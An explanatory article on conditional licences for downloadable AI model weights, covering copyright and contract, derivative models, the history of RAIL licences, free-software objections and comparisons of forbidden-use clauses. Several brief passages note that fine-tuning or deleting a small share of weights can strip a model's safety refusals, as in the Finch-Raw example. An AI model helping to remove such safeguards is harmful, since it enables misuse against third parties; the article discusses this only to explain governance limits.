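# Conditional Licensing of AI Model Weights

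## What a model-weight licence is and what it tries to govern

A model-weight licence is a legal document that sets out who may copy, run and modify a trained AI model, and on what terms. Developers attach such licences to models that anyone can download. Some require little more than a copyright notice. Others forbid particular uses, such as harassment, or require certain companies to negotiate a separate agreement before they sell access to the model. Developers have no technical means of enforcing these terms once someone has the file, so they use conditional licences to try to keep some control by legal means.

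The number of people such terms could reach grew quickly in 2026. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from Vercel, a company that routes software developers' requests to many different models. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, handled 7% of the traffic Vercel observed in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. Most popular open-weight models carry few conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository of more than three million models, and found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences. Another 17.8% had custom licences that list forbidden uses, and 3.4%, all from Google's Gemma family, had a separate use policy. Restrictive terms seem to be becoming more common,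 though. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which tracked downloads on Hugging Face over time, found that open-use licences were losing share to licences with acceptable use policies, which are developers' lists of forbidden uses.

### Weights, hosted access and release

The weights of a model are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Training starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions, as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains. Running the model also requires inference software, which carries out the arithmetic that the weights specify. Anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite this software without much trouble, but training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars,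 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The weights are therefore the part worth controlling. Most developers who publish weights keep their training data and training code private, which is one reason "open-weight" and "open-source" have different meanings.

A developer can also offer a model without giving out the file. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests through a website or an API, which lets other programs send them. The developer can read the requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. In January 2024, after a political action committee used OpenAI's model to build a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, OpenAI cited its usage policies and banned the account without needing to go to court.

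Providers that host their models have imperfect control over how customers use them. Henderson and Lemley note that monitoring requires reading material that may be confidential, and that it is unclear how much monitoring providers do. They also cite research in which customisation costing less than a dollar, bought through OpenAI's own interface, produced a version of ChatGPT with no safety guardrails. The provider can still cut off such a customer afterwards.

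A developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall every copy, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A repository can take the model down, which deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person will find a copy that somebody else has stored. Safeguards are also easier to remove, because users can change the weights that produce them. Research cited by Henderson and Lemley found that deleting 3% of a model's weights can be enough. The developer also cannot count on fixes reaching users. When the French company Mistral published its Large 4 model in October 2026, it acknowledged that the model might make cyberattacks easier and planned to tighten the safeguards over the following months. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) observes that people who run the weights themselves get those improvements only if they download a new version.

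A licence governs only the weights a developer has decided to release, and the developer has full control over them only before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that because release is irreversible, every step taken before it is more important. Some developers act on this by holding models back. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a risk-management framework that includes restrictions on opening the weights of future models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Others publish late, or publish only a lighter version of their best model, as *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes.

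The contrast is less sharp in practice for the largest open-weight models, which do not fit on a desktop machine. The standard version of Mistral Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, so most teams that want it will need a data centre or a hosting provider. A hosting provider runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. It can monitor its customers and cut them off much as OpenAI can, but it is not the company that wrote the licence.

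### Copyright, licences and contracts

Copyright gives the creator of an original work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it. A licence is the copyright owner's permission for someone else to do these things, and the owner can attach conditions to it. A contract is an exchange of promises that binds the people who made them.

Copyright can be enforced against anyone who copies a work without permission, whereas a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a photographer lets a magazine print a new picture in one issue. If the magazine prints it again, it infringes the copyright. A stranger who copies the picture from the magazine also infringes, although he has never dealt with the photographer. Now suppose an archive holds the only print of a picture whose copyright has expired. The archive can still make the magazine promise, before it hands over a scan, to print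 the picture only once. If the magazine breaks that promise, the archive has a claim against the magazine, but not against a stranger who copies the picture from it, because the stranger promised nothing.

It is unsettled whether model weights are more like the new photograph or the old one, though Henderson and Lemley suspect the old one. The answer matters because model licences are usually written as though the developer held a right over the weights. The Chinese developer MiniMax's licence for its M2.7 model, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (2026), begins "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge", limits that permission to non-commercial purposes, and requires prior written authorisation for commercial use. If MiniMax holds no right over the weights, nobody needs its permission to use them, and to enforce its terms it has to show that the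 user agreed to a contract.

Chae and colleagues explain that an open-source licence is a one-sided grant, which takes effect whether or not the user has clicked on anything. But a separate acceptable use policy binds a downloader only if she consented to it, or if the law treats what she did as consent. US courts have been sceptical of terms behind a link that the user had no good reason to notice.

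### Modified models

People who download weights often change them. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on additional data, to suit it to a task or change how it responds. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a new one, for instance by averaging them. Compression shrinks the file by storing each number less precisely (quantization) or deleting numbers that matter little (pruning), so that the model can run on cheaper machines. Distillation trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher".

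For licensing, distillation differs from fine-tuning, merging and compression, which all start from the original file, because the student model need not contain any of the teacher's weights and the person who trains it may have seen only the teacher's answers. Developers can also combine these methods. Researchers at Stanford built a small model called Alpaca by training the weights of Meta's Llama on answers collected from OpenAI, so both companies' terms applied to it.

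Modified models make up a large part of what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 21% of downloads on Hugging Face to fine-tuned models, 16% to models given a further round of general training, and 4% to quantized ones. Models modified at least twice accounted for 7%. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the site, traced fine-tuned models back to their parents and found sprawling family trees. For a developer's licence terms to have much effect, they therefore have to apply to people who never downloaded anything from that developer.

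### Private governance and the motives behind it

Private governance is rule-making by private bodies that works, in effect, as public policy. Brookings' *What Is Private Governance?* (2016) gives the example of UL, the company whose safety standards apply to electrical appliances across the United States. Brookings identifies three features of such rules: they carry authority, affect people beyond the group that made them, and have a substantial impact. A for-profit company can govern in this sense alongside its ordinary business.

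A licence term against harassment clearly affects outsiders, since the person it protects is neither the developer nor the user. Its authority is more doubtful. Private rules acquire authority when the public accepts them, when courts rely on them, or when governments enforce them or write them into law. Henderson and Lemley, writing in 2024, knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms. The Brookings chapter's rough test of impact is whether government would have to make the rule if the private body had not. Government plausibly would have to make a rule against harassment, but it would not have to make hosting companies pay the developer. A clause requiring that payment looks more like an ordinary commercial term included in the same licence as the bans.

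The chapter's main worry about private rule-makers is that nothing obliges them to consult the public or answer to it, and this applies fully to model developers. Henderson and Lemley conclude that statutes, "not private fiat", should separate good uses of AI from bad ones.

Developers most readily say that they restrict the use of their model weights to prevent misuse. Responsible AI Licenses, a volunteer initiative that drafts licences with lists of forbidden uses, objects that researchers who release their work must give up control over how others apply it. Restrictions can also help a company's reputation, because it can show officials a list of prohibited uses whether or not it ever enforces the list. When a US government agency asked in 2024 how open models might affect people's rights and safety, Meta pointed to the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibits.

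Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, warns that companies running open weights themselves may get no indemnity, a promise from the developer to cover their losses if the model's output infringes someone's rights or does harm. Developers have an interest in leaving that risk with the user, and a licence that bans dangerous uses may help them argue that the user chose to take it.

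Some licence terms also protect the developer's commercial interests. Mistral lets almost anyone use Large 4 commercially, but companies that sell access to models need a separate licence. Mistral sells such access itself, so the clause protects its income and burdens its rivals. Other terms restrict rivals more directly. The Llama 2 licence barred people from using the model or its outputs to improve any competing language model, a restriction Meta lifted with Llama 3.1. Henderson and Lemley have little sympathy for such clauses, because the companies that write them trained their own models on other people's content.

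The commercial motive can still work in favour of openness. Without a conditional licence, MiniMax might not have released M2.7 at all. RyanLeeMiniMax, who pushed for the release inside the company, wrote on Hugging Face that colleagues had disagreed over whether to open the model, and that the licence was "the best outcome I could get".

### One model, from release to end user

Suppose a company called Northfield publishes the weights of a language model, Finch, in a public repository. The licence lets anyone run and modify Finch but forbids using it to harass people. Mara, a hobbyist, downloads the file, fine-tunes it so that it stops refusing crude requests, and uploads the result as Finch-Raw. Quill, a small firm, runs Finch-Raw on rented servers and sells a writing app built on it. Dan, one of Quill's customers, uses the app to write two hundred threatening messages to his former wife.

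If Northfield had kept Finch on its own computers, it could have closed Dan's account. Because it released the weights, the control that a hosted provider would have is divided among several parties. *Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay by Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, says that the developer controls training, testing and the decision to release, the repository controls what it displays and who can download it, and the firm that builds the product controls what the system can access and what it logs. Buytaert wants public rules to address each party separately, whereas Northfield's licence has to cover them all.

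To do that, Northfield needs a legal right to restrict what people do with weights they already have. That right might come from copyright in the weights. It might also come from a contract, but Mara is the only person involved who ever dealt with Northfield.

It needs a clause that covers what happened. A ban on harassment covers Dan's messages. Quill sold a general writing tool and Mara only made the model more compliant, so whether the ban covers them depends on whether it forbids only harassing people with Finch or also enabling others to do it.

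For the ban to then reach Quill's customers, Mara must have been obliged to attach it to Finch-Raw, and Quill to put it in its customers' terms. Some licences impose such duties. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes one, written by the project for its model, that requires anyone who shares the model, modified or not, to include the same or similar restrictions. If Mara ignored her duty and uploaded Finch-Raw under a permissive licence, Quill and Dan may never learn that the ban exists.

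Someone also has to detect the breach. Quill may have logs. Dan's former wife has the messages, but nothing in them points to Finch. Northfield has neither the logs nor the messages, and Chae and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor what others do with them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation as a topic for further research.

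The conditions also need a sanction. Quill can close Dan's account in minutes, and the repository can take Finch-Raw down. Northfield can tell Mara that her permission has ended, and can sue. But the copies of Finch-Raw on other people's machines will keep working whatever a court decides.

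## What model licences took from open-source software

Programmers faced a version of Northfield's problem long before anyone published model weights. They wanted to give their work to strangers and still control some of what those strangers did with it. The free software movement, which began in the 1980s, found a partial answer in copyright licences that accompany every copy of the program. People who later drafted AI model licences copied much of this method, including the rule that anyone who passes the work on must also pass on its terms. But they rejected a principle the movement treats as fundamental, that a licence may not restrict what people use the software for.

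### How copyleft works

Copyright protects a program from the moment someone writes it. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a legal guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe, calls copyright a "foundational pillar" of the legal framework behind free software. The movement relies on copyright even though it wants everyone to be able to copy programs, because an author who gave up her copyright would lose any say in what happened next. A company could improve her program and sell the result without releasing the source code, the human-readable text that programmers need to change it.

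Copyleft uses the author's copyright to prevent this. Suppose Inés writes a program that directs traffic on home networks. She keeps the copyright but gives everyone permission to run, copy, change and distribute the program without paying or asking her. Anyone who distributes the program, or a modified version of it, must use the same licence and offer the source code to whoever receives it.

A manufacturer downloads the program, improves it and tests it in its own offices. It has no obligations to anyone yet, because it has not distributed the program. Once it sells a hundred thousand routers containing the improved version, it must offer the buyers that version's source code, which they may change and share in turn. The buyers get their permission to use the parts Inés wrote directly from her, so the manufacturer cannot give them fewer rights than it received. If it refuses to provide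 the source code, its own permission ends and every further router it sells infringes her copyright. A US appeals court accepted in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can be copyright infringement.

The GNU General Public License, or GPL, is the best-known licence of this kind. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, omit the requirement to share on the same terms, and the open-source movement accepts both approaches. Under the third clause of *The Open Source Definition*, the movement's standard for licences, a licence must allow others to distribute modified versions under the original terms but need not require them to do so.

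### The rule against restricting use

The Free Software Foundation considers software free if its users have four freedoms. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* numbers them from zero and defines freedom 0 as "the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose". The other three cover studying, changing and sharing the program.

The Open Source Initiative adopted the same rule for more practical reasons. The GNU Project's *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* says that the free software movement regards users' freedom as an ethical imperative, while open source aims to make software better. In *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, the Initiative defends its ban on discriminating against "any person or group of persons" by saying that software benefits from the widest possible range of contributors. The next clause says a licence may not stop anyone from using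 a program in "a specific field of endeavor".

The Initiative applies these clauses strictly. An open-source licence may remind people to obey the software export laws that some countries have, but it may not make obeying them one of its own terms. If it did, someone who broke an export law would lose the author's permission as well as facing the legal penalty. By the same reasoning, an open-source licence may not forbid even illegal uses. The Initiative also tells authors that they cannot keep their programs from bad people: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

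Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) describes a case where this principle was uncomfortable. Its writer interviewed people building an open-source tool for deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another person's body. Most deepfakes online are pornography of women who did not consent to it. One developer disagreed with some uses of the tool but felt unable to stop them.

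### Earlier licences that banned harmful uses

Some programmers had already tried to stop such uses. The best-known attempt is the licence for software that handles JSON, a common format for exchanging data. It copies the generous wording of the MIT licence and adds the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) note in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* that this sentence breaks the Open Source Definition, and they doubt that it has much effect, since most users can convince themselves that they are not doing evil. Debian, a volunteer project that builds a free operating system, classed the licence as non-free.

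Later drafters were more specific. *Ethical (open) source (licenses)* describes the Ethical Source Movement, which wants developers to have a say in how their work is used. Its licences variously bar uses that violate human rights, uses that help extract fossil fuels, and companies that illegally overwork their developers. The Civil Software Licenses in effect exclude the defence industry. Their drafters accept that the terms probably do not count as open source and call them "civil open source" instead.

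Supporters of these licences start from the author's position. *I don't want my software to kill people* argues that ordinary open-source licences already restrict how people may combine, modify and share code, so a few more restrictions "are not a stretch". It also argues that an author who gives work away for nothing should not have to accept that someone might use it to kill. This shows why authors may reasonably want such terms, but it does not address the purpose of the existing restrictions. Copyleft limits distributors so that the next user has as much freedom as the last one, whereas a ban on military use reduces the next user's freedom for the sake of somebody else.

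Use restrictions were also routine in commercial software. Contractor and colleagues point out that commercial licences often limit a customer to internal use or to particular countries. They also cite a proposed set of "ethical license terms" for robots, which would require privacy settings to be on by default and every robot to have a kill switch. A company that sells software under such terms usually knows who its customers are, and can negotiate with them, audit them or stop supplying them. Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, combined commercial-style use restrictions with the open-source practice of giving permission to the whole public.

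### From the RAIL proposal to Stable Diffusion

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the first proposal for such licences to 2018. According to the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, the volunteers behind the proposal set up the initiative in 2019, and their first licences covered source code and finished applications.

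Contractor and colleagues, several of whom belong to the Initiative, argued for the idea in a 2022 conference paper. Researchers were under pressure to publish their code and models, but some feared what others would do with them. In 2019, OpenAI had at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of that fear. Companies and governments had published dozens of unenforceable ethical guidelines, and legislation was slow. The paper presents a licence as a middle course between publishing without restrictions and not publishing.

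Its sample licence is based on Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, with an added list of forbidden uses. Anyone who distributes the software must include a complete copy of the licence, a requirement the paper compares with the way the GPL keeps software open as it changes hands. The termination clause, which has no equivalent in open source, lets the licensor disable the software through instructions built into it and take possession of all copies "wherever located" if a user breaks the restrictions. A file of weights would not normally contain such instructions.

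Some of the paper's other examples do not involve malice. One sample clause forbids using a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States to forecast the weather elsewhere, where it predicts poorly. Another would bar using an image-captioning model to describe scenes to blind people, because a wrong description could endanger them. The licences were meant to turn a developer's knowledge of a model's weaknesses into binding terms.

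BigScience, an international research collaboration, applied the method to the weights of a large language model when it released BLOOM in 2022. It had written the licence with the RAIL Initiative. The restrictions applied to the weights and to models derived from them, but not to the underlying source code, which BigScience had obtained under ordinary open-source terms. The licence's drafters call it the first "OpenRAIL" for models in an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. After the release, they realised that Meta had recently published several models under licences that also qualified as forms of RAIL.

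The variety of licences prompted the Initiative to define its terms. A RAIL must forbid certain uses and require anyone who redistributes the work or builds on it to impose at least the same bans. The prefix "Open" means the work is free of charge and people may relicense it, and their own versions of it, on any terms that keep the bans. A final letter shows what the bans cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator also released in 2022, had an OpenRAIL-M licence that its developers adapted from BLOOM's.

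The number of models under such licences then rose quickly. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 RAIL-licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. By then they made up 24% of models there that stated a licence, second to Apache 2.0 at 38%, though RAIL ranked fourth by downloads. The model counts overstate how many people chose the terms independently, because anyone who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and uploaded the result had to keep its restrictions, and image generators were the most common type of model under RAIL licences.

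McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences for well-known projects. The developers said they wanted to share their work but worried about how it might be used, and that existing open-source licences did not fit their needs. One wanted terms against harm to people or property, which matters more when the software controls a robot. Another said drafting a licence was "not our expertise". Four people are too few to represent thousands of developers, but their remarks suggest one reason a ready-made licence spread.

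### What RAIL kept and what it changed

OpenRAIL keeps the outward form of an open-source licence. Anyone may use, modify and share the model without payment or negotiation. The developer keeps whatever rights it has in the work and uses them to attach terms. Those terms still apply when the model is passed on, as in copyleft.

OpenRAIL licences pass on different terms, though. If Inés had put her program under one, the router manufacturer could have kept its improved source code secret and charged for copies, as long as its customers agreed to the same list of forbidden uses. The Turing Way, a handbook for researchers, points out that no OpenRAIL licence requires people to release modified versions on similar terms overall. They only have to keep the usage restrictions. The handbook suggests that a future version of the licences could add full copyleft, which would require people to share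 their modifications as well as pass on the restrictions.

| Licence | Anyone may modify and share | Duty to disclose source code | Forbidden uses | What modified versions must carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | Yes | No | None | Copyright notices |
| GNU Affero GPL (copyleft) | Yes | Yes | None | The same licence |
| OpenRAIL-M | Yes | No | A list | At least the same forbidden uses |

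Most of this table is based on the RAIL Initiative's own comparison of licences, which treats use restrictions as separate from openness. The Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative consider a licence open only if it has no such restrictions.

### The objections and the replies

Stallman gives the fullest argument against use restrictions in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He argues that a term against fraud adds little where fraud is already a crime. A term against torture would fail where it is most needed, because the program's author would have to enforce it through the courts of a state that may itself be doing the torturing. Terms against lawful activities might have some effect, but they would impose the author's personal morality on strangers. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals, for instance, and would not want an animal-rights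 group to stop them through a software licence. He compares use restrictions to selling pens with conditions on what the buyer may write.

RAIL's supporters reply that some harmful uses are not yet illegal. McDuff and colleagues accept that governments are better placed to deal with a technology in the long term, and offer licences as a way to fill the gap until then. That gap has narrowed since they wrote, because the EU's AI Act, which they describe as a recent proposal, is now law. New laws do less to weaken their other argument, which is that the same model can be safe for one use and dangerous for another. An error-prone translation model may be fine for leisure but dangerous for medical documents. A statute can hardly set separate rules for every model, but a developer knows where its own model fails. The comparison with pens is weak here, because a pen works equally well whatever it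 is used to write. However, this argument only justifies restrictions based on a model's defects, and does not explain why a developer should decide whether an army may use a model that works well.

Contractor and colleagues say that RAIL licences can "democratize the definition of responsible use", since each developer can write terms that reflect its own view. Stallman objects to developers having this power. Contractor and colleagues concede part of his point, which is that people who reject the terms must give up the benefit of the work. They also suggest settling conflicts between dataset licences and model licences by letting the people whose data went into a system vote on the terms.

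Stallman also objects on practical grounds. An operating system contains hundreds of components, and if each author banned something different, users would have to check every licence before every task. The seven RAIL licences that McDuff and colleagues compared overlap a good deal, but some have a much longer list of bans than others, and a developer who combines work under two of them will probably have to obey the stricter list. McDuff and colleagues therefore want standard wording, an online form that generates licences from a menu, and software that checks a project's components for conflicting terms. These would reduce the confusion but give each developer less freedom to write its own rules, and that freedom was part of the licences' original appeal. Conflicting terms may be less of a problem for models than for operating systems, because most modified models descend from one or a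 few parents.

Some conflicts cannot be resolved this way. Version 3 of the GPL forbids anyone who passes software on from adding restrictions. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can put a RAIL licence on work that includes GPL code, although Apache 2.0 code allows it. The drafters of BLOOM's licence avoided the problem by restricting only the weights.

RAIL's drafters tried hardest to correct vagueness, and they only partly succeeded. Their weather clause is exact. Another sample clause forbids helping to distribute "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda". This is more specific than "Good, not Evil", but an honest campaign manager, novelist or satirist could still have to guess whether it covers them.

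Stallman predicts that restrictions will drive users to proprietary software. The download figures give his prediction some support, since RAIL models made up a larger share of the models on Hugging Face than of the downloads. But the licence is only one of many reasons to choose a model. Users who dislike restrictions can also use one of the many open-weight models under Apache 2.0 or MIT instead of a proprietary service.

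He does leave authors one legitimate way to influence how their software is used, which is to decide what it can do. They don't have to write a feature that mainly serves uses they disapprove of. This advice is harder to follow with a large language model, because the same ability lets it write a persuasive letter or a persuasive scam. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests, but users can undo that training, as Mara did with Finch.

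The Free Software Foundation applied its position directly to RAIL in April 2026. *RAIL* (wxie, 2026), a repost of the foundation's summary, says that a software licence that denies users their freedom is "by definition nonfree and unethical". RAIL's drafters would probably accept that their licences are nonfree by the foundation's definition, but calling them unethical requires an argument. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the foundation's argument that RAIL licences do not require developers to release their training data, training settings or source code, so a company can use them to keep power over users while appearing ethical.

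This is as true of the MIT and Apache licences, which the foundation accepts as free, as it is of RAIL, so it is more an argument for copyleft and fuller disclosure than against use restrictions. The foundation recommends releasing software under strong copyleft and entrusting the copyrights to organisations that can afford to enforce them. Entrusting copyrights in this way would also help RAIL's supporters. Contractor and colleagues worry that an independent developer could not take on a large corporation, and propose that groups of developers share lists of violations and seek free legal help together.

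### Whether restricted models are "open"

Developers value the word "open", but people use it in different senses. An article in The Conversation arguing for OpenRAIL describes it as similar to open-source software with conditions added. McDuff and colleagues say the label matters to developers who want to show that others can share and modify their work much like open-source code. TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, by contrast, calls licences such as Meta's Llama licence "pseudo-open". The Open Source Initiative post *On the emerging landscape of open AI* observes that RAIL's creators give more thought to enforcing responsible behaviour than to openness, which they more or less take for granted.

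The Initiative has tried to settle the matter for AI with a separate standard, the Open Source AI Definition, released in 2024. Beyond licence terms, it requires a developer to release the weights, the code used in training, and either the training data or a detailed account of it. *OSI AI* (2024) criticises the definition for requiring that the code carry licences approved by the Initiative and that the weights carry "OSI-approved terms". The Initiative's older definition for software never mentioned the organisation, so anyone could apply its criteria to a licence, but the new wording makes the organisation's approval part of the test. Like a model developer, the Initiative is a private rule-maker, though it governs the use of a label, while the developer tries to govern what people do.

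In 2026 the Open Source Initiative has mostly been concerned with materials missing from model releases. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), it welcomes open-weight models because people can run them on their own machines and fine-tune them, but says that the weights alone give users only some of the four freedoms, and only to a degree. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer cannot fully investigate without the training code and information about the data. The Initiative cites Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, as a model that provides all this. Researchers used Olmo to study how a model memorises and forgets information during training. Ai2 had earlier released one of its training datasets under a licence that restricted how it could be used.

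A model can therefore fall short of the Open Source Initiative's AI definition in two independent ways. A developer might publish weights under Apache 2.0, with no restrictions on use, but keep the data and code secret. Another might publish everything but forbid military use. The first case is common. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that five of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla survey had licences the Initiative approves, but warns that this does not mean they meet the definition. The second case also fails, because the Initiative still describes the four freedoms as ones people exercise without asking the rights holder's permission.

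Some observers no longer treat whether an AI model is open as a yes-or-no question. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, argues that code is either open source or not, but that AI needs a spectrum from closed to open, and that the G7 governments seem to agree. The Open Source Initiative is reconsidering the details of its definition, and in November 2026 it announced that it had held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future, the *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

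### Visible duties and hidden conduct

A copyleft breach often leaves evidence in public, because a company that sells a product built on copyleft code gives every customer a copy of that code. Someone who buys a router with Inés's program inside can ask for the source code, and will know if none arrives. If the manufacturer doesn't mention that it used her code, somebody has to examine the product to find it. A company that only runs a modified program on its own servers has distributed nothing, so the ordinary GPL does not oblige it to release anything. The Affero version of the GPL is meant to close that gap by extending the duty to programs that people use over a network.

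Use restrictions usually concern what people do in private. Contractor and colleagues compare a photograph posted online without permission, which its owner may well come across, with spelling-correction software, whose unlicensed use is much harder to notice. A language model is closer to the spelling corrector, as Dan's untraceable messages illustrate. Contractor and colleagues suggest that licensors could require annual audits or regular reports on use. Such terms suit a company with a few dozen known customers, but a developer with anonymous downloaders would not know whom to audit. Supporters of these licences recognise the difficulty. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) treats the licences as a key tool of responsible development but calls for better ways to track whether users follow them.

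Buyers of the router, and rival programmers who want to build on its source code, benefit if the manufacturer obeys the licence and publishes that code. They therefore have a reason to look for breaches and some idea of whom to blame. Dan's former wife has reason to complain too, but she may not know that a model was involved. A manufacturer that has withheld its source code can usually put things right by publishing it, but complying with a model licence later can't undo harassment.

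Unlike the use restrictions in an OpenRAIL licence, the duty to pass them on applies to distribution, as copyleft does. Anyone can check whether the licence for a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face still contains the original restrictions, although the page doesn't show whether the people who downloaded the model are obeying them.

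## Clauses that prohibit harmful uses

Lists of forbidden uses mostly cover the same subjects. McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 restrictions from seven licences into 22 types, and found that almost every licence had restrictions on discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking. Most covered privacy, but only some mentioned health care or military use. The licences differ more in how they define a breach. Some bans apply only if the user meant to do harm, some apply if harm results, and a few apply to conduct that may be harmless and legal.

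### What the lists forbid

BigScience (2022) turned BLOOM's licence into a general one, the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, which any developer can attach to a model. The first of its thirteen bans covers any use that breaks an applicable local, national or international law. The other twelve apply even where the conduct is legal. BigCode, the project behind the code-writing model StarCoder, later adapted this licence. Its guide to the new version explains that some countries have no laws against some of the listed uses, but that the licence imposes the same bans everywhere.

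Several of the twelve prohibitions depend on the user's purpose, such as the ban on using the model "for the purpose of" exploiting or harming children. The bans on discrimination also cover effects, so an employer who screens job applications with the model breaches the licence if the results disadvantage older applicants, even by accident. The ban on personal information covers any information that "can be used to harm an individual", such as a home address, regardless of the user's purpose or the actual effect.

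The BigScience licence bans medical advice altogether. The RAIL Initiative explains that BigScience listed uses that could cause harm through either the user's intent or the model's technical limits. The medical ban seems to rest on those limits, since an unreliable model could cause harm even when a doctor uses it with good intentions.

For medical uses, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans only unlicensed practice. A hospital doctor who asks a model to interpret a blood test probably doesn't breach that policy, but does breach OpenRAIL-M. Meta's policy also forbids military work, which OpenRAIL-M doesn't mention.

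| Subject | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 policy |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Verifiably false content, if the purpose is to harm others | Disinformation, as a form of intentional deception |
| Harassment | Defaming, disparaging or harassing others | Harassing others, or promoting, inciting or facilitating it |
| Impersonation | Without the person's consent | Without consent, authorisation or legal right |
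| Medicine | All medical advice and interpretation of results | Unlicensed practice |
| Policing, courts and immigration | Generating information for these purposes | No separate ban |
| Military use | No separate ban | Forbidden, along with espionage and nuclear applications |
| Malware | No separate ban | Forbidden |
| Removing safeguards | No separate ban | Forbidden if intentional |

In the Finch example, Dan breaches either list because he wrote the threatening messages. OpenRAIL-M forbids using the model to harass others, which neither Mara nor Quill did, so they have probably not broken that ban. Meta's policy also forbids users to "facilitate" harassment or "allow others" to use the model for it. Quill could be in breach if it knew what Dan was doing and kept his account open, though the policy doesn't specify how much a company must know or how hard it must look. Meta's policy also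 forbids intentionally removing safety measures. Mara fine-tuned Finch to stop it refusing requests, so she would be in breach even if nobody misused Finch-Raw.

The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Google's earlier Gemma models, include a separate Prohibited Use Policy. Chae and colleagues compared that policy with the terms for Llama 4, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion. All five forbid harming people, breaking the law and deceiving others. The Gemma policy also restricts sexually explicit content, much of which is legal and made by consenting adults. DeepSeek's list resembles OpenRAIL-M's, with bans on discrimination and automated decisions, but also bans military use.

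Drafters who adapted OpenRAIL-M found some of its bans too broad. One forbids placing the model's output in "any context" without a notice that a machine generated it. Read literally, this covers an email to a colleague that the model helped to write. BigCode limited the ban to public contexts. It also rewrote the ban on impersonation, which now depends on whether the purpose is to deceive rather than on whether the person consented.

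The Stable Diffusion version of the licence bans neither impersonation nor unlabelled machine-generated content, according to the RAIL Initiative's guide to the licences. This is surprising for an image generator, because BigScience gave deepfakes as its example of impersonation. Making a deepfake to humiliate someone would still breach the ban on harassment, but making an unlabelled, flattering fake of a politician might not breach the licence.

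### A ban on harmful falsehoods

The OpenRAIL-M ban on false information applies only when a user generates or spreads "verifiably false" content with "the purpose of harming others".

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a model for fifty reviews in which invented diners get food poisoning at the restaurant across the street. He knows that nobody fell ill, and he wants to ruin his rival. His conduct meets all three parts of the test even if he never posts the reviews, because generating them is enough.

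Suppose a campaign volunteer uses the model to write a leaflet accusing the mayor of closing three libraries. The council closed two and cut the third's opening hours to one day a week. The claim about the third is false, though the volunteer could argue that a library open one day a week is effectively closed. He wants the mayor to lose, but the licence doesn't define harm, so it is unclear whether losing an election counts. If it does, a careless mistake in any hostile leaflet could be a breach, because the ban doesn't require the user to know that the claim is false. If it doesn't, a volunteer who invented a criminal conviction for the mayor could argue that he only wanted to win.

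BigCode kept this ban and added a definition of harm. As an example of a breach, its guide describes generating code and attributing it to someone who didn't write it and doesn't know about the attribution. The example doesn't mention a purpose of harming anyone, so the drafters seem either to read the ban more broadly than its wording supports or to assume that false attribution is always meant to harm someone.

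The purpose test can also miss dishonest people. A man who uses a model to advertise a fake cancer cure wants his customers' money and may not wish them harm. The licence's other bans, on illegal uses and medical advice, would probably apply to him. Meta's policy prohibits what he does more directly, since it applies to anyone who intends to deceive. Some of the licences that McDuff and colleagues compared also cover falsehoods spread for economic gain.

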